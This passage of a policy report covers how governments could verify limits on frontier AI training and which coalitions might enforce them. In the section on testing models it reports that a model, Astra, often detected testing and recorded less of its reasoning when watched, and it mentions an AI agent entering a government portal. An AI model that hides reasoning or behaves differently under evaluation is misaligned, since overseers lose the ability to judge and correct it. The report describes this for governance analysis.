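These chips would draw about 29 megawatts (MW), as much electricity as a small town, so they would be hard to hide. But fewer chips are needed as training methods improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall to a third each year. Chips also improve, and the last column of the table assumes they get 40 per cent faster every year.

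| Years from now | Chips for the same model in 100 days, with better algorithms | With better algorithms and faster chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 9,600 | 6,900 |
| 2 | 3,200 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 1,100 | 390 |
| 4 | 360 | 90 |

Training runs also get cheaper as chip prices fall. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* estimates that the price of a given amount of chip performance falls by about 30 per cent a year. If other costs fell at the same rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $34 million three years later.

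Developers have mostly used these savings to train larger models. Training compute for frontier systems has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Inspectors enforcing an agreement that covers only the frontier can therefore concentrate on a few very large clusters, but an agreement meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger would require them to find smaller clusters every year.

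### The limits in the 2025 draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence. Their draft agreement, which the United States and China would lead, contains the most detailed limits so far.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² operations | No approval needed |
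| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored facility | Banned |

Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, so Scher and colleagues set the limits low. They estimate that several well-known models of 2025 are only slightly above the threshold for the ban, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10²⁴. People could go on using existing models. The low ceiling also leaves a margin for better methods, because a model trained with 10²⁴ operations in a few years will be more capable than one trained with the same number today.

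Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed above, they would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a group that stayed within the chip limit could hardly break the ban. But they would pass 10²² in 18 days, so small unapproved runs would still be possible.

The low ceiling makes a violation easier to hide. A run of 10²⁴ operations needs only about 290 chips for 100 days, and a cluster of 29,000 chips could finish it in a day. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four draft regimes whose bans begin anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A run of 10²⁷ operations would occupy 290,000 chips for 100 days, and governments would have a good chance of noticing it. But a ban that began there would leave a narrower safety margin, because developers could legally train far more capable models.

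### The methods compared

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Readiness | Secrets it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and supply-chain tracking | New chips that disappear after manufacture | Chips sold before the register began | Usable now, if manufacturers cooperate | Who owns how much computing capacity |
| Satellite images and power records | Large undeclared data centres | Sites below about 10 MW, and what any site computes | Usable now | Sites and their size |
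| On-site inspection | Missing or extra chips at a known site | Other sites, and most of what the software does | Usable now | Layout, capacity and suppliers |
| Checks on what a cluster computes | Undeclared training | Training disguised as permitted work | Prototypes | Possibly model designs and the pace of research |
| Hardware that reports or enforces limits | Violations on chips that carry it | Older chips, and chips that someone has tampered with | Perhaps five to eight years from wide use | Little, if the design works |
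| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and banned research | Small, loyal teams | Usable now | Whatever the person knows |
| Outside evaluation of models | Dangerous abilities that a model shows | Abilities that it hides | Usable now, if developers cooperate | The model's behaviour, and its weights if security fails |

### Tracking chips and finding data centres

Governments could build a register of new chips from ordinary business records. Factories would record each chip's serial number, and buyers would report where they installed the chip and whether they resold it. Astral Codex Ten describes similar rules in Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China, and compares them with American rules for addictive medicines, which require manufacturers and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. The comparison is a fair reply to people who say a chip register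 would amount to a surveillance state, but it applies less well to another part of Plan A, which would eventually let either government halt the chips remotely.

Governments would have more trouble accounting for the chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for, enough for more than 30 clusters of 29,000.

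Inspectors could also check a chip's location by having trusted servers send it a message and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this technique as novel but not invasive, and on-site inspection as established but invasive. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

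Nvidia's location tool covers 100,000 chips, about half a per cent of Epoch's total, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The company plans location checks for cloud firms outside the United States but had given no start date by 30 November. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That could show that someone had smuggled a chip abroad, but inspectors would still have to search for the building.

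Inspectors can find the largest data centres in satellite images without anyone's permission. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, which look out of place on a fairly small building. A program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Electricity records can help identify the largest sites, but a steady 10 MW load could also come from a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine.

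The 29,000-chip run would therefore be visible today if nobody tried to hide it, but within two years, training the same model would probably go unnoticed. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a determined government might already be able to hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They acknowledge that their 10 MW figure rests on a single study that used public data, and intelligence agencies may do better.

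### Checking what a data centre computes

At a declared site, inspectors can count the chips, compare serial numbers with the register, and use seals and cameras to check that none leave. This needs no new technology, and staffing it would cost little compared with the largest cloud companies' yearly investments. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325. Keeping one inspector at each site around the clock takes about five people, so at an assumed $200,000 a person the total would be between $335 million and $1.3 billion a year. There are probably many more such sites now, but even several times that sum would be small by comparison with those investments.

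It is much harder to find out whether the chips are training a new model or doing inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions. Engineers are working on several ways to tell the difference:

- **Classifying the workload.** Software looks for patterns in power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari reports 95 per cent accuracy at recognising AI training in cooperative conditions, but nobody has systematically tested this against operators who disguise their work.
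- **Re-running samples.** The operator declares every job, and inspectors repeat a random selection to see whether the results match. If 1 per cent of the declarations are false, repeating 300 jobs gives a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. Inspectors need a computer that both sides trust with the secrets in those jobs, and they also have to account for every chip's time, since an operator could leave a job out of the declaration altogether.
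- **Recording the traffic.** *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a method that covers everything passing between a data centre and the outside world, and does not require rivals to agree on a chip they both trust.
- **Slowing the connections.** Inspectors could restrict groups of, say, 128 chips to a slow link with the rest of the world. The link would carry text answers but not the constant exchange of data that large training runs need. Scher and Thiergart think that this would take only minor changes to existing equipment.

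Companies have started to build tools for checking what data centres are running. According to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026), Amodo Design re-runs parts of a workload to confirm that a data centre is using an approved model and not training a new one. This method cannot find undeclared data centres, and it depends on the operator's cooperation.

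A more modest proposal is to check how companies divide their compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log all its jobs and publish the share of its compute that goes into making models more capable. In the paper's example, a slowdown would cut this share from 66 to 20 per cent. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not withstand serious cheating, but argue that extra checks could hold the error to about 6 per cent. That is accurate enough to confirm a large cut, but not to rule out a single hidden run. For a company with a million chips, 6 per cent would be 60,000 chips, twice as many as the 10²⁶ run needs.

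Many engineers are focusing on proving that a data centre does only inference, which is easier than checking the size of a training run. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, cautions against relying on this approach alone. Inference-only verification could support a complete halt to training, but governments that wanted to allow some training would need checks on training as well. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, the blogger David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is not an expert, concludes that a pause today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that better tools would let them restart. Inspectors can confirm that a building has no power, but few governments would accept such expensive compliance.

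All these checks can reveal more than compliance. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* explains that a series of routine reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, where a country is short of chips and which sites do military work. An adversary could also store the reports and analyse them later with better AI. The article therefore recommends separating the compliance result from all other information, and letting the inspected side check what inspectors collected and kept. Nobody has yet shown that these safeguards would work against a capable state.

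### Chips that report on themselves

Some of these problems would be easier to solve if inspectors could get proof from the chip of what it had done. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but engineers designed the counters for finding faults, and an owner could probably falsify the counts. Lucid Computing, a company of about 50 people, is writing software that runs in a protected part of the chip and would let an outsider check whether the chip is training a model without revealing anything else.

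The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe how it would work:

1. The manufacturer seals the AI chip and a second processor in an enclosure that detects tampering.
2. The second processor sees all the data and instructions that enter or leave the chip.
3. It combines its records with those of other chips and signs a simple statement, for instance that a model took less than a certain number of operations to train.
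4. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases the secret key it signs with, so it can't sign false statements afterwards.

The processor could also enforce rules. It might halt an unlicensed training run, or stop working if the owner didn't install an update every three months. The owner or a group of states might set these rules.

Enforcement is a much bigger concession than reporting, because a government would have to let rivals influence whether its own data centres run. China is already suspicious. Free Times notes that China rebuked Nvidia in 2025 after American legislators suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely. A first agreement would have a better chance if the hardware could report on chips but not disable them. Both governments would also have to inspect the hardware's design and the factories that make it, since each would worry about a back door.

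None of these mechanisms is ready. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and another four years to get them into enough data centres. If better algorithms cut the number of chips needed by two-thirds each year, the 29,000-chip run would need only about 70 by the end of the shortest timeline, five and a half years. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about one version, which they think engineers could design and test in under two years and then attach to existing chips. Ansari argues sensibly that the hardware need not be impossible to break, provided inspectors can see when someone has broken it. The IAEA's seals work on the same principle.

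### Asking staff and testing models

Interviews and whistleblowers can reveal things that chips don't record, such as a secret project or a banned line of research. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier AI research, so inspectors could interview a sizeable share of them. If each member of a secret project had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 87 per cent with 200 members, but only 18 per cent with 20. People are less likely to talk if they live in a police state or believe that they are protecting their country. Secret projects will also need fewer people as AI takes over more of the research.

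Outside evaluators test a finished model directly, for instance by asking it to find security flaws or plan a biological attack. They need to know it is the same model the company uses, and the company wants to keep its weights secret. Protected areas on recent chips can run code that both sides have approved without revealing either side's data to the other, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced government.

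The larger problem is that a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that safety testers found OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. Astra also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

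Evaluations are useful even though a model can hide an ability, because it cannot demonstrate one that it lacks. A model that breaks into a test network has proved that it can, while a failure is only weak evidence that it can't. The Call for Control's institution should therefore let a dangerous test result trigger a meeting of states, but should not treat a harmless result as proof that a model is below the threshold. A large amount of training compute could serve as a second trigger that does not depend on how the model behaves.

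### Ways around the checks

A developer could split a training run across several sites. Six sites with 5,000 chips each could carry out the 10²⁶ run, and each would be too small for satellites to find reliably. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking the chips instead of looking for buildings. Slow external connections would also make it difficult for declared sites to join a split run. Both measures would work well for registered chips, but not for the million or so that may have no known owner.

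Those older chips will still matter when new ones far outnumber them, which will happen soon. As Scher and colleagues argue, the danger depends on how many chips nobody monitors, however small their share of the total. An old stockpile may even become more dangerous for a time, because its chips fail gradually while better algorithms make the remaining ones more useful. If every new chip went straight into the register, investigators would at least have to do the main search only once, when the agreement begins.

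Better methods are a more serious threat to compute limits, partly because progress can come in jumps. One study cited by Scher and colleagues found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at once. They would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training, and check compliance through interviews and by looking for unfamiliar methods in permitted training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that monitoring known chips cannot rule out progress in secret data centres. A fixed compute limit might work for a few years on its own. Adding research limits could make it last longer, but governments would be relying on some of the weakest evidence and restricting a good deal of legitimate science.

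Developers can also make a finished model more capable through post-training or by letting it spend more computing time on each answer. The draft agreement's 10²³ limit covers post-training but not the extra computing time. Scher and colleagues accept that if just running a model is dangerous, governments will have to control inference too, and they see this as a reason to stop before anyone trains such a model. Otherwise, inspectors would have to monitor far more sites, including many that handle customers' private data.

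Limits on training do not stop a thief from using stolen weights, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so security has to prevent the theft. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes buildings with one-way data links and strictly separated systems that could protect weights even from the most advanced states. RAND says companies could build them now with proven technology, but the limited connections and fixed software make them unsuitable for most commercial services. Inspectors could still check a company's security before it trains a model that would be dangerous if stolen.

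### What the proposed institution could check now

Verification tools are not mature enough to check a compute limit that lets ordinary business continue, but inspectors could already check several simpler duties. The US government maintains that the tools are not mature enough for an international treaty, according to Free Times.

| Duty | Could inspectors check it now? |
|---|---|
| Registering new AI chips | Yes, with the cooperation of the few countries that make them |
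| Declaring large data centres | Mostly, for sites above about 10 MW that nobody has hidden |
| Letting outsiders test a model before release | Yes, but passing the tests would not prove that it is safe |
| Protecting model weights | Yes, at declared sites |
| Reporting serious incidents | Partly, since victims and staff can reveal some that a company leaves out |
| Halting all training at a declared site | Yes, if the chips are switched off; not yet while they serve customers |
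| Keeping each training run below a compute limit | Only for companies that cooperate; against a cheating state, it needs trusted hardware or a shared computer for re-running jobs |
| Avoiding banned research | Not reliably |
| Limiting how much compute a finished model uses | Not yet |

The institution could start with the first five duties and test its tools for the others in countries that volunteer. It could also practise on export controls, because the United States already wants to know where its chips go. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether slowing AI down would do more good than harm, but they recommend developing verification technology faster. Researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere have also begun to work together on verification. In November, Shih, Song and colleagues examined what the two countries could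 check and where the limits are in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026).

Even with better tools, governments will have to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. According to War on the Rocks, neither number came from a technical expert. The two sides also disagreed about procedures, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that needed inspections. For AI, governments should agree early about how large a hidden training run they could tolerate, because engineers need that number to design adequate checks.

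## Combining a fast coalition with a global body

A coalition, meaning a limited group of states that agrees rules among itself without waiting for others, can usually move faster than a global body, partly because fewer disputes can delay an agreement. A coalition of 20 states contains 190 pairs of members that could disagree, while the UN's 193 members form 18,528. But inspectors can only check countries that let them in, so the choice of first members largely determines how much of a technology the agreement covers. Governments outside the coalition also had no part in writing its rules, so they have less reason to regard them as legitimate and may not help when the coalition needs them.

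The table compares five groups that could act first on frontier AI. Each would be less effective on engineered biology than on AI, because so many countries have capable laboratories that a coalition on biology would have to grow quickly to be useful.

| First members | Share of frontier AI covered | Speed | Legitimacy with other states | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and China | Most | Fast if both leaders want it, otherwise nothing happens | Low | Either can end it at any time |
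| Middle powers, such as the Call's signatories | Very little | A year or two for a treaty | Moderate | No right to enter the main laboratories |
| A club that trades market access for compliance | Any company that wants to sell to the club | Several years, because it needs tests and auditors | Low among those shut out | Retaliation, and loss of the best AI products |
| China's World AI Cooperation Organization | Possibly Chinese developers, no American ones | One year from proposal to signature | High in much of the Global South, low in the West | No power to test or inspect |
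| The network of AI safety institutes | Western models whose makers cooperate | Already running | Low outside its members | No legal powers |

### Starting with the United States and China

After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, their governments each announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House wrote "SI", for super intelligence, its name for all AI.

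Most frontier AI developers are in the United States and China, and a channel between the two countries could prevent an especially dangerous misunderstanding. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who writes that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion was not deliberate.

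According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the channel was still not working in mid-November, and senior officials contacted each other directly instead. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. That would be useful, but comparing methods is a much smaller step than letting the other side run the tests.

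Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI, and not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions. In the vaguer official Chinese account, Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put the military understanding in a written statement. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi had affirmed in writing that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more decisions, but the evidence for it is one official's television interview. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained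 open.

Nobody has published a definition of an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in September, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. An investor quoted by The Straits Times asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would be at each end of the line.

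Older hotlines show why these details matter. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon, and in 1987 they agreed to open centres for exchanging such messages around the clock. China and the United States have had less success. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

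A usable definition for AI could cover any case in which a system run from one country, without its operator's instruction, enters computers in the other that control power, water, money, health care or weapons. Duty officers would have to send a first notice within hours, even if they knew little. Each government would also need to make its own companies report to it quickly. A government could still abuse the channel by ordering an attack and then calling it an accident, so a notice should include technical records that the other side can check.

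A much more ambitious plan, the 2025 draft agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence, would also begin with the United States and China. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement, and a technical body below it would coordinate restrictions and verification. Other states with significant power over AI development could join the council later. Scher and colleagues want few governments to decide because the limits may need to change quickly, and each additional government whose consent is required would slow that down.

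They still want nearly every country to join the agreement itself. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up. The coalition would therefore offer other states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and put pressure on those that refused, starting with export controls on chips and chip-making equipment.

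This is the most coherent plan for covering the technology, but probably the hardest for other countries to accept, because most of them would have to obey limits set by a council on which they had no seat. Neither founder could outvote the other, so a quarrel over Taiwan or tariffs might paralyse the council. There is also little sign that Washington wants it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump after the September summit: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks American confidence gives Trump more room to approve talks, but considers an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. His doubts seem right for inspections, but an incident channel needs little trust.

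### What middle powers can do on their own

The leaders who signed the Call for Control don't have to wait for the United States and China. They could agree on what companies must report after an incident, share the results of their own tests and train inspectors on data centres in their own countries. They have reason to do this now, since an American company's agent has already entered an Australian government portal. Larger states could then join a working system after a more serious incident, when governments would have little patience for designing one.

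Some of them have leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-making machines, which depend on optics from the German company Zeiss. The leaders of both countries signed the Call. In principle, they could block sales to chipmakers whose customers train frontier models without outside checks. But ASML's machines also contain American parts, which give Washington some control over where they are sold, and a boycott would harm the Dutch and German economies and provoke the United States. The threat is more useful for gaining a place in negotiations than for forcing a laboratory to accept outside checks.

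The main weakness of this route is coverage, because almost all the systems that worry these governments come from companies outside their jurisdiction. A coalition of middle powers might also create the impression that someone was dealing with the problem while most frontier training continued unchecked. It should therefore publish what share of the world's training compute its rules cover, even if that share is embarrassingly small.

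### Selling access to the market

Middle powers can influence foreign companies by restricting access to customers in their markets. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. Auditors would judge whether each government enforced minimum safety standards on the AI developers in its territory. Member countries would refuse to import AI products from uncertified countries, or goods made with such AI, and would not sell those countries AI chips.

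Aviation has a similar arrangement, in which the US Federal Aviation Administration rates other governments' safety oversight, and airlines from a country that fails cannot add new services to the United States. The members of the Montreal Protocol banned trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries an extra reason to join. A large enough loss of trade or market access can lead a state to join even if it isn't persuaded of the danger.

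What a club can demand depends on the size of its market. Suppose a company makes $10 billion a year in profit, 30 per cent of it from club countries, and outside testing would cost it $200 million. It will accept the tests, because refusing would cost it $3 billion. If the club demands a pause that the company expects to cost half its profit, the company will give up the club's market instead. Market access can therefore secure testing and incident reports, but is unlikely to secure a halt from a developer that hopes to dominate the world economy.

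Europe already has the beginnings of such a club. The AI Act requires companies, wherever they are based, to assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable general-purpose models they offer in the European Union, and to report serious incidents. Extending these rules to other countries would need a shared test and a way for countries to recognise each other's results.

The club would also create problems for its own members. If a leading American developer stayed out, members' hospitals and businesses would have to use weaker products. Members might also face American tariffs, which Trump threatened in 2025 against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. Customs officers can't stop people from downloading a model whose weights are public. Poorer countries would suffer most if certification required expensive laboratories, since they could lose export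 markets over AI they had only bought from someone else. A fair club would require certification only for countries where companies train frontier models.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more signed at the end of that month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The Russian site Klerk later reported a total of 38.

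SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists WAICO's first 37 signatories, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Iran, Ethiopia and South Africa. Together the 37 have nearly half the world's population, according to one Chinese estimate. No member of the G7 or the European Union was among the original signatories, according to The Business Times' *Waico*.

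WAICO has a Council of all members, which takes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, two thirds of the members must be present, and they decide by two thirds of those voting if every effort to reach consensus fails. With 38 members, a quorum would be 26, and 18 votes would pass a decision if all 26 voted. The same calculation gives 14 votes for the original 29 signatories, though Magliveras gives 13. Decisions are easier to pass under this rule than in the UN's conventional weapons talks, and no member has a veto.

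The agreement creating the World AI Cooperation Organization needed only three ratifications to take effect. Magliveras worried in August that an organisation meant for the whole world might begin with three members, two of whom could decide everything. China's legislature has now ratified the agreement (Mchunu, 2026, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*), and the Russian broadcaster Vesti reported that the Russian government accepted it in November. According to Klerk, it took effect on 26 November. Members will pay according to a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, but the organisation may also take money from companies, individuals and other governments if the Council approves. A large donor, most obviously China or a Chinese company, could therefore gain more influence over the organisation than any member has through its vote.

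WAICO's mandate covers only civilian AI. It is supposed to match countries that need AI with suppliers, train people, encourage open-source software, and align national rules and technical standards. Its stated purposes include addressing AI risks, but its listed functions do not include inspections or safety tests. As it stands, it would therefore add little protection against loss of control. A later decision on common standards could change this, because those standards might also apply to Chinese developers.

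For many governments, WAICO's appeal is more practical. Any state may apply to join, whatever its political system, and the conference where China launched WAICO offered 5,000 AI training places to developing countries, according to CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026). António Guterres attended the launch and said that every nation needs a seat at the table, as Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports. WAICO itself operates outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

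In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared the plan for WAICO with 14 other AI bodies and texts. They scored each by adding its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracting its emphasis on rights and safety. WAICO scored +2 and the EU's AI Act scored −2. Western-led groups mostly choose members by shared values or capability and concentrate on rights and safety. Only WAICO and the Chinese initiative that preceded it combined a high score with membership open to all.

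The finding fits what both sides say about themselves, but the gap is smaller than it sounds. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics is also open to every state and scores +1. The formula treats safety as the opposite of development, so a body that took both seriously would score in the middle. The scores for WAICO come from founding statements China made before anyone had signed the agreement, and such statements tend to promise more than treaties deliver.

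### Rival blocs and the countries in both

In November, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains as part of Pax Silica, an American-led group founded in December 2025. VOA reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, asked about it, said China opposed closed and exclusive groupings in AI. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* reports that a Chinese institute made the same complaint about rule-making by the G7. The danger for a new coalition is that each bloc will see the coalition's safety standards as a way for the other to promote its own industries.

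China has tried to keep WAICO from looking like a closed bloc. Its ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join WAICO before the Shenzhen meeting, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. China also invited the European Commission, which had already signed up to Pax Silica for the whole EU, as the Azerbaijani site Zerkalo reported. Neither seems likely to accept soon, but the invitations make it harder to describe WAICO as a group that excludes Western countries.

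Despite their rivalry, WAICO and Pax Silica both share signatories with the Call for Control. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed both the Call and the WAICO agreement, while Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the Call and the Pax Silica declaration. These six are the only group of governments represented on both sides, and they could insist that the proposed institution's definition of an incident also appear in WAICO's standards and in Pax Silica's work on security. They might fail, since each depends on one or both of the great powers for trade or technology.

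### The safety institutes that already test models

Several governments set up public institutes after 2023 to test advanced models. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, the European Commission, Singapore and Kenya, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" as the United States had already done with its own institute.

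In November 2024, several institutes ran their first joint exercise, testing the same Meta model and comparing results. They found that small differences in how they set up a test could change the scores, which makes it harder for one country to rely on another's evaluation. If the same model scores above a capability threshold in London and below it in Singapore, the two governments will disagree about whether a duty tied to that threshold applies. The institutes can work on such problems without a treaty, and American experts take part even though their government rejects global governance.

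The network is therefore the fastest coalition available. But China is not a member, the institutes that are members can't compel a company to hand over a model, and a government can order its own institute to stop cooperating. Making the network a treaty body might damage it, because the United States would probably leave. A coalition could instead pay the network to develop tests, then write the results into the coalition's own rules.

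### How nuclear suppliers set terms for the world

The Nuclear Suppliers Group shows how rules made by a few states can reach many. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The following year seven nuclear exporters, including the Soviet Union, began to meet privately in London. By 1977 the group had grown to 15 and had agreed on a list of items that a supplier should sell only if the buyer accepted safeguards. The IAEA published these guidelines in 1978.

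The group has no treaty and no secretariat. Each government applies the guidelines through its national export laws, and members decide by consensus. This made the rules quick to adopt but easy to neglect. The group did not hold another full meeting until 1991, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret programme. In 1992 the members extended the rules to equipment with both civilian and military uses. They also agreed not to sell nuclear items to a state outside the five recognised nuclear powers unless it had accepted IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material.

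The group now has 48 members, including China, which joined in 2004. When the Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea and Iran in 2006, it used the group's lists to define many of the goods that no state could supply to them. A list that a few exporters had drawn up in private thus became binding on every UN member, at least for exports to those two countries.

Many developing countries resented this. They had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly for its promise of peaceful nuclear technology, and a group of suppliers had then added conditions without asking them. The group strengthened their complaint in 2008 when, under American pressure, it exempted India, which had never joined the treaty, from the rule on full safeguards. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand objected but gave way. Countries that had renounced the bomb could see that having a large market and a powerful ally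 counted for more than keeping the rules.

India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016, and China has blocked it under the group's consensus rule, pointing out that India is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries outside the group could also supply what members would not. The smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had centrifuge parts made in Malaysia, which was not a member. An AI coalition that controlled chips would face the same problem with any country that had the skills to make parts but no stake in the rules.

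### How a task force reached 200 jurisdictions

The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to combat money laundering. It began with 16 members and issued 40 recommendations in 1990, on matters such as how banks identify customers and report suspicious payments. Today the task force has 40 members, though it suspended Russia in 2023. The recommendations are not a treaty, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to the task force's standards.

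It spread them in several steps:

1. Members reviewed each other's laws and published the results.
2. Regional groups with similar aims brought in countries that had no seat in the task force, and now carry out many of the reviews.
3. The task force named places that did not cooperate. Between 2000 and 2006 it listed 23 of them, and it still publishes one list of high-risk countries and another, usually called the grey list, of countries under closer monitoring.
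4. Banks read the lists and became more cautious about doing business there, so governments had a financial reason to change their laws.
5. In 2005 the Security Council strongly urged all UN members to implement the recommendations.

Most of the enforcement came through financial markets. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in 2021 that going on the grey list reduced capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of its GDP. Many listed countries passed the required laws. It is much less certain that these laws reduced money laundering, because nobody can measure laundering well and a country can pass a law without enforcing it.

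Small offshore financial centres objected that rich countries had written the rules and then punished others for breaking them. The United States was a good example. In its 2016 review, the task force gave it the lowest mark for transparency about who owns companies, but never put it on the grey list. Banks also closed the accounts of charities and money-transfer firms to avoid trouble, which hurt families who depend on money from relatives abroad. Some governments used the rules as a pretext to harass civil society groups.

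The IMF and the World Bank restrained the task force when it sought their help with its reviews in 2002. Their members wanted a more cooperative process, and the task force needed the two institutions' staff and wider membership, so it agreed not to begin new rounds of its first blacklist during a trial period.

An AI coalition could copy the reviews and the regional groups almost unchanged. The lists would transfer less well. They hurt the listed countries because banks everywhere need access to dollars and to the large financial centres, most of which were in member countries from the start. A list of countries with poor control of frontier AI would matter if chip sellers and cloud companies acted on it, and the most important of these companies are American. Without the United States, a coalition could still embarrass a government but could not cut off much of its access to chips and cloud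 services.

### Deciding which part does what

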